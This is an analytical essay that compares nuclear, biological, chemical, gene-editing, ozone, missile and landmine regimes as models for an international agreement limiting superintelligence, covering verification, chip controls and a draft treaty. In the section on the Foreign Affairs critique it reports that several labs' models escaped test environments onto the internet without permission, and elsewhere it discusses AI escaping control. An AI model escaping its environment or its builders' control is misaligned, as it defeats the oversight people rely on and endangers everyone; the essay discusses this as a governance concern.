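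On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran told the agency the same day about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). Inspectors were due to see the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors still have not seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a wider American and Israeli war began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

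Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. Since then Iran has kept them out of every site that the strikes hit. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they can no longer verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. In November 2026 the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The strikes badly damaged the plants, and Iran is not known to have built a bomb. But eighteen months later nobody outside the country can say where the most dangerous material is.

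Iran argues that it can't open its sites while the American president threatens to bomb them again, and Russia and China support this argument. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no state may suspend its obligations unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. In September the board reported Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China each have a veto. Washington has offered up to $20 million for information, and Iran complains that this could turn inspectors into spies.

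Iran's case, whatever its merits, fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can endanger the inspected country. Both times, military action followed the agency's findings. If rivals treat an inspector's report on a data centre as grounds for bombing the centre, states will have good reason to refuse inspectors.

The attacks also revived calls for Iran to leave the treaty. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, reports that by October 2026 members of parliament had signed ten bills for withdrawal. It also summarises the views of Hossein Mousavian, a former diplomat who wants Iran to stay in the treaty even though he considers it unjust. He thinks that leaving to build a bomb would make Iran more vulnerable to attack before it had a deterrent.

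### Why only nine?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but he was describing a possibility, so the gap between fifteen and nine does not by itself measure success. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them did, China and Israel by that date and India and South Africa later. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on his list, also acquired it.

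Many countries could have built the bomb and chose not to, for reasons that often had little to do with inspectors. A critique of the nuclear analogy, published by Foreign Affairs in September 2026 and in Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval, gives these explanations.

| Country | What ended the programme |
|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | American pressure, backed by protection, trade and the threat of losing military aid |
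| Sweden, Switzerland | Cost |
| Argentina, Brazil | Democratic governments that preferred regional cooperation |
| South Africa | The end of apartheid, after it had built six warheads |
| Libya | Long American and British pressure |
| Iraq, Syria | Israeli air strikes |

The entry for Iraq is doubtful, since Iraq was closest to a bomb ten years after the strike. The rest of the table suggests that the treaty alone doesn't deserve the credit. With Iran, which has stopped short so far, and the four countries that built weapons and kept them, the list comes to fifteen countries, five of which built a bomb. The regime looks excellent when judged across 190 countries, but most of those never tried to build one, and it looks only moderately good among those that did.

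American pressure worked best on allies, who depended on the United States for their defence. Such pressure could also work for an AI agreement in South Korea, Japan or Britain, but it would have less effect on China.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

States that don't want nuclear weapons have good reason to sign a treaty against them. If most members are such states, few members will pursue nuclear weapons even if the treaty has no effect. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons and will pursue them whatever they sign. If 5 of those 10 join, along with 85 of the other 90, then under 6% of members pursue weapons, compared with 50% of non-members, even though the treaty changed no country's decision.

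By 2016, thirteen statistical studies had looked for a link between treaty membership and nuclear proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to seek or get the bomb, and seven found mixed results or nothing significant. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu then tried to address the selection problem directly. They used countries' observable characteristics to estimate how likely each was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were otherwise very similar. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that they estimated a country's chance of pursuing weapons in a given year at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

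The matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants the bomb hides the fact, so two countries may look alike in the data but differ in whether they want it. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that a hidden difference would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. The number of cases is also small, and a few disputed dates for when a secret programme began or ended can change the results of studies like this. The CSIS article concludes that statistics may never settle the question, since nobody can rerun history without the treaty.

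Case histories provide a little evidence. Other governments acted on what inspections revealed about North Korea and Iran, and inspections confirmed Libya's disarmament. Kaplow (2015) found that a state's record of joining nuclear agreements significantly affects whether others take on the burden of enforcement when it seeks the bomb.

This evidence makes it likely that the treaty caused some of the restraint, by making weapons programmes easier to notice and harder to excuse, but it probably caused much less than the whole sixfold difference between members and non-members. Coe and Vaynman attribute much of the treaty's early success to the two superpowers, which each held back their own allies. If they are right, an AI treaty with good inspectors but no agreement between the United States and China would lack the main cause of the nuclear treaty's early success.

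### Three differences between uranium and AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model for AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), citing three differences between the technologies.

AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, so restricting it costs more and affects more people. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) makes the related point that a nuclear programme can stay peaceful by never making bomb-grade material, whereas AI has no separate "mode" for harmless uses. For example, a system that helps chemists design drugs can also help someone design a nerve poison.

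That is a good argument against treating all AI like uranium, but it is weaker against a ban that covers only the largest training runs and leaves existing applications alone. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to separate, because a centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material by enriching the uranium further. The dispute with Iran is about this. Still, Iran could have bought its reactor fuel abroad, whereas a country that gave up large AI training couldn't buy what it had given up.

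Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons because nobody can withhold its ingredients. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description, but in their view nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese firms are learning to make them, and developers need fewer of them as methods improve.

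Nuclear controls were looser than they are sometimes made to sound. Uranium ore is common, but the machinery and skill to turn it into bomb material were scarce. Pakistan and North Korea acquired both, and Iran's centrifuges came from a smuggling ring. The controls never put these inputs out of reach, but they made acquiring them slow, expensive and hard to hide. Chip controls can do the same for a while.

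Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's value instead rises gradually with performance, as it does for aircraft or engines, so an agreement has no natural threshold to enforce. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

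The exception covers the most important case here, Good's intelligence explosion. If it happened, having superintelligence would make a larger difference than having the bomb ever did. But nobody knows where the critical point is, and a company might pass it without noticing, whereas seismometers can detect a nuclear test from the other side of the world. Governments would have to set the limit early, which would prohibit some models that are valuable and perhaps quite safe, and they would face constant pressure to move it.

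### What the Foreign Affairs critique adds

The Foreign Affairs critique argues that admirers of the nuclear order give it too much credit, because it could do almost nothing to stop states that were determined to have the bomb and could bear the pressure. It adds that governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives are developing AI faster than states can regulate it. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two.

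When companies control AI development, an agreement is harder to negotiate because they can lobby against it, but it could be easier to enforce. A company has offices, bank accounts and staff who can go to prison, and it can't close its borders to inspectors as North Korea did. Enforcement gets much harder once a government decides to protect the company or take over its project.

AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. This alarmed officials in Washington, but according to the critique, such incidents are unlikely to sustain public pressure for a lasting system of oversight. The lack of a comparable disaster may matter less than it seems, however. In Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historian of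 the IAEA argues that it is too simple to say the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Four more countries tested weapons in the 23 years between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Where chips can stand in for uranium

Supporters of the nuclear model answer that advanced chips are scarce physical objects that a few plants produce. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a system modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. Klyman and Piliero, who doubt the analogy overall, accept this part of it. Few states can now assemble the computing power for a leading model, just as few could enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

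| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Amount needed over time | Nearly constant | Falls perhaps threefold to sixfold a year |
| Making a second one | Takes as much material again | Takes a copy of a file |
| Proof that someone has it | Usually a test explosion | No agreed sign |
| Main builders | Governments | Companies |

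The reply holds for a country that has no chip industry and wants to train a frontier model from scratch. Such a country is in roughly Libya's position, because it must buy thousands of conspicuous machines from suppliers who can refuse, and then find people able to use them. Its chips would also be outdated within a few years, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for far longer.

It does not hold for China, which makes its own chips and could supply others. China is more like the Soviet Union in 1946, when the plan could not have worked without Soviet consent. It also does little against small training runs, which need fewer chips every year, or against anyone who has copied a finished model. Copying a model leaves the original in place, a problem nuclear inspectors have never faced with bombs.

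Another weakness is that inspectors have no instrument yet for determining whether an AI model is dangerous in a way that experts on both sides would accept. Fujimoto and Benz, who defend nuclear arms control as a guide for military AI, describe a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. With AI, inspectors can count chips and check what the chips were used for, but they must infer the danger from that.

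The critics would rather build on institutions that manage technologies already in wide use. Horowitz and Kahn suggest bodies that set standards, such as the one for civil aviation. Klyman and Piliero prefer limits on behaviour, like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding naval incidents. These arrangements are easier to join and would probably reduce accidents and misuse. But they assume that an outsider that ignores them endangers mainly itself and its neighbours, as an unsafe airline does. They would not stop an outsider from building a system that could escape everyone's control.

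### Would a few violators be few enough?

Four countries outside the treaty have nuclear weapons. The world has survived this because a bomb harms nobody until someone decides to use it, and anyone who does can expect retaliation. Luck also played a part. According to the Foreign Affairs critique, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

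Deterrence offers no such second barrier against an AI that its own builder can't control. The builder doesn't choose the disaster, so threatening the builder can't prevent it once the system is running. If each outsider that builds such an AI has an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88% with twenty builders. It is 34% with four, the number of countries that defied the nuclear treaty and kept their weapons. An AI agreement that did as well as the nuclear one would remove more than half of the danger but still leave an unacceptably high risk. If the chance per builder were 1%, the figures would be 18% with twenty builders and 4% with four.

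An agreement as effective as the nuclear regime may be good enough for AI systems that are dangerous mainly when someone wants to do harm with them, because threats still work on states and police can pursue smaller groups. But to prevent superintelligence that nobody can control, an agreement would have to succeed every time, even with countries like Pakistan and North Korea, where the nuclear regime failed.

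## What do the rules on other dangerous technologies show?

Inspectors can count bomb-grade uranium because it is rare and hard to make. Governments have also tried to control germs, nerve gas, edited embryos, refrigerants, missiles and landmines, most of which take far less equipment than a nuclear bomb. Someone has broken or evaded each of these rules. The cases differ in how long that went on, how others found out, and what happened to those responsible.

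### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult that government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then greatly expanded its own bioweapons programme. Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes that employed roughly 30,000 people at its height, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how big the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat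 institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had gone on for twenty years (Paris 2002).

Biopreparat's record weakens the hope that whistleblowers will expose a covert AI project. Even if only 3,000 people there understood what it was for, one senior defector in about sixteen years is a rate of about one in 50,000 per person per year, compared with the 1% assumed in the earlier example. The Soviet Union let few scientists travel and punished those who talked, so the rate should be much higher in an open country.

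The violation had few consequences. After the Soviet collapse, Biopreparat's institutes accepted American aid, but the Russian defence ministry refused to let Westerners visit its own biological sites, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons*.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1994 to negotiate ways of strengthening it, and by 2001 they had a draft protocol that would require governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence work. Klotz (2019) notes that the Obama administration later refused to support the protocol for the same reasons. He thinks both governments missed the point, because the protocol's main purpose was openness rather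 than proof of compliance. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard not to conclude that the two decades since the rejection have been wasted.

The American objection was partly right. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. A vat that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its owner can clean it before inspectors arrive. But the Soviet programme, with 30,000 employees, would have had much more to hide than a single vat. Regular visits would at least have forced the Soviet Union to invent explanations for dozens of sites and keep them consistent for years.

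### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members must declare any stocks, destroy them under supervision, and let inspectors into chemical plants that could make weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest arsenal any treaty has eliminated under inspection, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

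Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it, but no government has publicly demanded one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence. It borrows the idea for an AI treaty but makes inspections harder to start, because a majority of a fifteen-member council would have to approve each one. The UN Security Council's five permanent members would have permanent seats on this council, but no veto.

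Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed them. But Syria had kept some weapons back, and its forces later attacked Syrians with sarin and chlorine.

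The OPCW worked out much of this while Syria was still denying it. Its experts found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, and by October 2021 its investigators had blamed the government for as many as four attacks, according to the United Nations' *Syria's Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention*. In the debate reported there, Russia called the organisation a politicised tool of Western states. The United States had bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, but the OPCW did not punish Syria until April 2021, more than seven years after Syria joined. Syria then lost its rights to vote, sit on the executive council and hold any office (OPCW, 2025). It was the first member to face such a penalty.

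The hidden weapons were found only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that inspectors working with the new government found a large undeclared cache in May 2026. Syria added a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration in June and destroyed 42 bombs under supervision in August, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Much work remains, because Assad's government had declared 26 sites and the OPCW suspects that there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

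Inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was false, but could not find what was missing while the government obstructed them. An AI agreement has to prevent dangerous AI from being built, so knowing that a country is probably hiding a data centre would be of limited use without the power to get inside.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known case of a non-state group making chemical weapons. It recruited trained chemists and spent tens of millions of dollars on a plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. Sarin made in smaller batches killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Police had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound months before the subway attack. They planned a raid, but the cult learned of it and attacked the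 subway two days before the raid was due.

The chemical convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no law against making sarin. Parliament passed one within weeks. The cult's materials were ordinary industrial chemicals, and a lack of skill held it back most. Its biological weapons failed completely, partly because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. A similar group today could ask an AI model for help with what it didn't understand, which is one reason to worry about who can get capable models.

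### Cloned and gene-edited babies

In 2001 the UN General Assembly began work on a treaty against human reproductive cloning, the production of a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Almost no government wanted to allow reproductive cloning. But some also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which researchers create cloned embryos to develop treatments, and countries such as Britain refused. The Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

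According to the United Nations record of the debate, Britain called the declaration a "weak, non-binding political statement" that would not affect its research. China voted against the text although it opposed reproductive cloning. Singapore's representative complained that every country had agreed on banning reproductive cloning until others "hijacked" the initiative. The countries that demanded a broader ban lost a narrow one that might have been binding. Campaigners for an AI treaty could make the same mistake if they try to cover every harm from AI as well as superintelligence.

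The declaration also asks states to prohibit genetic engineering "that may be contrary to human dignity". It provides no way to check whether they comply and no penalties if they don't. Thirteen years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, altered human embryos with CRISPR, a cheap and widely available gene-editing tool, to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Two of the embryos became twin girls. Their descendants could inherit the changes.

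National regulations, hospital ethics boards and professional norms failed to stop He Jiankui. He forged the ethics approval, and some American scientists knew of the project and did not make it public, according to headlines in The Scientist. No authority caught him before the news broke in November 2018, when a journalist found the trial in a public register and He Jiankui announced the births himself. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

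Most of the firm law came afterwards. Before 2018, China relied largely on administrative rules and ethical guidelines (Li, 2026, *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*). Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime there since March 2021, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*. A 2024 guideline also bars all clinical research on heritable gene editing.

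This gene-editing case is the closest parallel to a lone developer ignoring a UN resolution on AI. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, said in the Financial Times article *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that "hundreds, if not thousands" of scientists could have done the experiment if they had "the money and stupidity". If the number was 1,000, about 999 held back, and the forbidden experiment still happened.

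The restraint still deserves some credit. Nobody has shown convincing evidence of a cloned baby, though one sect claimed a birth in 2002. National laws, the loss of funding and the contempt of colleagues probably all contributed. So did the limited reward, since doctors already had safer ways to help an HIV-positive father have a healthy child. He Jiankui mainly stood to gain fame, which required him to publicize his work. By contrast, a company could earn billions from a forbidden AI model, and a government could use one without announcing it.

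### Ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. These gases include CFCs, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Governments report what they produce and trade, and scientists independently measure the gases in the air.

The protocol also uses trade restrictions to penalize countries that stay out. UNEP's *Article 4* bars members from buying the controlled gases from non-parties or selling the gases to them. Members must also discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the gases. An exception allows trade with a non-party that can show it is meeting the limits, so a country that refuses to sign can still avoid the penalty by complying.

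Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives much of the credit to this threat, which was so credible that members never had to carry it out. Rich countries had also contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 to cover poorer countries' costs of complying. Barrett concedes that the circumstances were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, replacing the gases was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were in the best position to sell the replacements.

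The main known violation involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Members had banned its production from 2010, but the amount in the air then fell more slowly than it should have. In 2018 scientists announced that global emissions in 2014–2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above their 2002–2012 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. NOAA, an American government science agency, runs one of the two networks that measured the rise.

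Researchers then used air samples from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and models of how winds carry gases, to find the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* put the increase from eastern mainland China at 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers.

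China announced inspections, and its officials reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants. According to Empa's *International team to tackle atmospheric pollution*, they also said they had found only very small amounts of banned gases compared with what the air samples implied. But air measurements showed that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, and that those from eastern China returned to about 5,000 tonnes, their level before 2013. Without independent measurements, other governments could not have checked whether China's enforcement had worked.

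The violation still lasted for about five years before anyone announced it. NOAA's team estimates that in the meantime manufacturers put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 into products, from which it will leak for decades. The ozone layer can withstand such a delay because the damage builds up slowly. An AI agreement would have to detect violations much sooner, since a site with 1,000 H100 chips can reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

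The protocol also has a large gap. It doesn't limit gases that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and Lickley (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, expect 3.6% of production to leak, about seven times the earlier estimate. These leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by six to eleven years. Exemptions for approved AI research could create similar gaps.

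Negotiators of an AI agreement would do well to copy how the Montreal Protocol changes its limits. Its members can tighten the limits on gases it already covers by a special two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against. By Barrett's count, they adjusted or amended the protocol seven times in its first eleven years. An AI agreement would need to move faster, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would let the head of the enforcing agency lower the FLOP limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

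### A missile club and a treaty that members left

The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is an informal understanding between suppliers and has no inspectors. Members agree to be very reluctant to export any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to control sales of parts. The regime helped end Argentina's Condor II missile project, which depended on European suppliers and could not withstand American pressure.

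The regime was much less effective where a supplier stayed outside it. North Korea copied Soviet Scud missiles and sold its versions to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. In the early 1990s American intelligence agencies concluded that China, another outsider, had sent missile parts to Pakistan. The United States twice imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and lifted them both times after China promised to respect the regime's limits. Members also loosen the rules when they face competition from outsiders. In 2020 the United States, acting on its own, relaxed the strictest limits for slower drones, partly because China was selling drones to customers that Americans had turned away. An agreement to withhold AI chips would face the same pressure once China could export good ones.

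The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty shows what can happen when a threatening neighbour stays outside an agreement. The treaty bans its members from using, making, keeping or transferring antipersonnel landmines, and 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines under it. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Members report on their own compliance, and a coalition of campaign groups publishes its own findings every year.

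The Mine Ban Treaty allows members to leave after giving six months' notice, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all did so, citing the threat from Russia. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The remaining members expressed "regret". Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The mines Poland wants would alone equal more than a quarter of the number that all members had destroyed.

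Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty doesn't let a country withdraw during a war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty, which the other members rejected as unlawful. Photographs and videos on social media had suggested that Ukraine had new mines, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since produced and used them, including types that drones drop.

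The treaty also influenced the United States, which never joined it. Abramson writes that for about two decades the country made no new antipersonnel mines and, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, did not use any. But it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 its defence secretary dropped most of the remaining restrictions. A country outside a treaty can therefore restrain itself voluntarily for years, but one new administration can end that restraint.

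The landmine treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. Losing five members leaves most of the treaty's benefit intact, because a field without mines in Croatia is safe whatever Poland does. An AI agreement banning a system that could harm everyone would not have this protection, because a single member that left out of fear of a rival might build the banned system itself.

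### How AI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| | Ease of detection | Value of cheating | Substitutes | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very low | Doubtful for most armies | Other weapons | None |
| Chemical weapons | High after use, low for hidden stocks | Low for strong armies, higher for a regime fighting rebels | Other weapons | Limits on trade in some chemicals |
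| Cloned or edited babies | Low until someone announces it | Low, mainly fame | Other fertility treatment | None |
| Ozone-depleting gases | High, but slow | Modest savings | Good and fairly cheap | Loss of trade in the gases |
| Long-range missiles | High once tested | High | Aircraft, in part | Members refuse to sell parts |
| Landmines | Fairly high after use | High for states that fear invasion | Other defences, in part | None |
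| Frontier AI | High for very large sites, low for small ones | Potentially enormous | Existing AI, in part | None yet |

Six cases cannot establish a general law. They were chosen because they are well known, which excludes any violation that nobody discovered. The ozone rules worked best, but they also score well in every column, so the table can't show whether their success came from the trade threat, the air sampling or the cheap substitutes. Barrett's emphasis on trade rests on economic reasoning and one success.

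A large AI project is about as visible as a missile programme, because satellites can see the cooling equipment and suppliers know who bought the chips. A small one is more like a vaccine laboratory, where the same equipment can do legal or illegal work. In the ozone case, anyone with an instrument in the next country could measure the violation without permission, but AI violations cannot be measured this way.

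AI seems to compare worst with other dangerous technologies on how much a country could expect to gain by cheating. No country thought that CFC-11 would let it dominate its rivals, and the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it considered them of little military use. Fear of the technology itself could discourage cheating, since germs may infect the army that releases them and a superintelligence that nobody controls would harm its builder too. But that fear deters only governments that believe the danger is real.

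Substitutes would satisfy some of the demand. A hospital that wants help reading scans, or a company that wants cheaper programming, can use existing AI, which the draft treaties would still allow. But a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals has no harmless alternative, just as Poland decided it had no adequate replacement for mines on its border.

Negotiators have the most control over what countries lose by staying out. The draft from If Anyone Builds It would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. That is stricter than the ozone rules, which allowed trade with non-members that complied. An AI agreement could copy that exception by letting members sell chips to any non-member that accepted the inspections.

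Such a penalty would hurt China, which makes its own chips, far less than a country that imports them. It could in principle hurt even the United States, whose chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on American military protection, so they probably would not impose it.

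## What could be done about a state or developer that refuses?

Governments can respond to an outsider with anything from a court order to an air strike. The mildest measures work on states or developers that need something from the government imposing them, such as a licence, chips or access to customers. If an outsider needs none of these, only sabotage and force are left, which could start a war.

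### National law

A government has more power over companies on its own territory than over those elsewhere. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An executive order that month had asked only for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the country now has one in practice. OpenAI, for example, at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

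The Commerce Department needed neither a new law nor another country's consent. But Anthropic had already trained both models, and it still had the weights after it withdrew the models from customers. To prevent superintelligence, a government would have to stop the training run itself. National law is also useless against a project that the government owns or wants to protect.

### Blacklists and closed markets

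If a developer's own government won't act, other countries can penalise that government. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes forty recommendations for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, and experts from other countries assess how well each government applies them. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone, but it puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list", which in recent years has held only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Banks then do most of the enforcing, because business with a listed country requires more checks and carries more risk. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida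 and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates went on the grey list in 2022, tightened its enforcement, and came off about two years later.

An AI version would judge governments rather than companies. In a 2023 paper, Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met its standards. Other countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. This suits the problem of outsiders because a government can't avoid a blacklist by refusing to sign an agreement. However, North Korea has been on FATF's black list for more than a decade and still has nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China has ever been on the black list or the grey list. The method works best on countries that need foreign business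 and can't retaliate much.

Another proposal relies on "middle powers", countries with sizeable economies but few or no frontier developers. They would let a company sell AI services in their markets only if its models had passed agreed safety tests. The European Union already has some of this power, and can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order the model off the market. A group of such countries could start without waiting for the United States or China. But a company that used a superintelligence only internally would never have to submit it for testing. The company's home government might also retaliate. Donald Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms.

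### Withholding chips

Refusing to sell chips hurts a country without a chip industry far more than it hurts China. It also takes time to work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects an outsider's stock to shrink as its chips wear out and become obsolete, though better training methods would let the outsider do more with the chips it has left.

Suppliers could also keep some control over chips they have already sold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence, or that shut down if someone moves them to a forbidden country. A supplier could then disable a smuggled chip without finding it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work on existing chips whose location is unknown, because the owners could refuse to update the software. Buyers may also be reluctant to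 depend on chips that a foreign government can switch off, which would help any manufacturer that sold chips without the feature.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, combines these measures with much harsher ones. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The treaty would begin as an agreement between the United States and China. These two countries would form its Executive Council and might remain the only members. Both would have to agree to every council decision. A technical body would track chips and review training, but either country could veto its decisions. The two could also amend the treaty for everyone else.

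The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, caps unmonitored H100s at sixteen, and forbids giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit the training code and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body can pause the run if the model looks dangerous. Chips that work together on a task count as one group towards the cap, even if they are in separate buildings.

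The limit on further training matters because an outsider can start from an open model. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only six months to reach 10^23. So the cap on unmonitored chips does much less to stop someone from improving an existing model than it does to stop them from training a new one.

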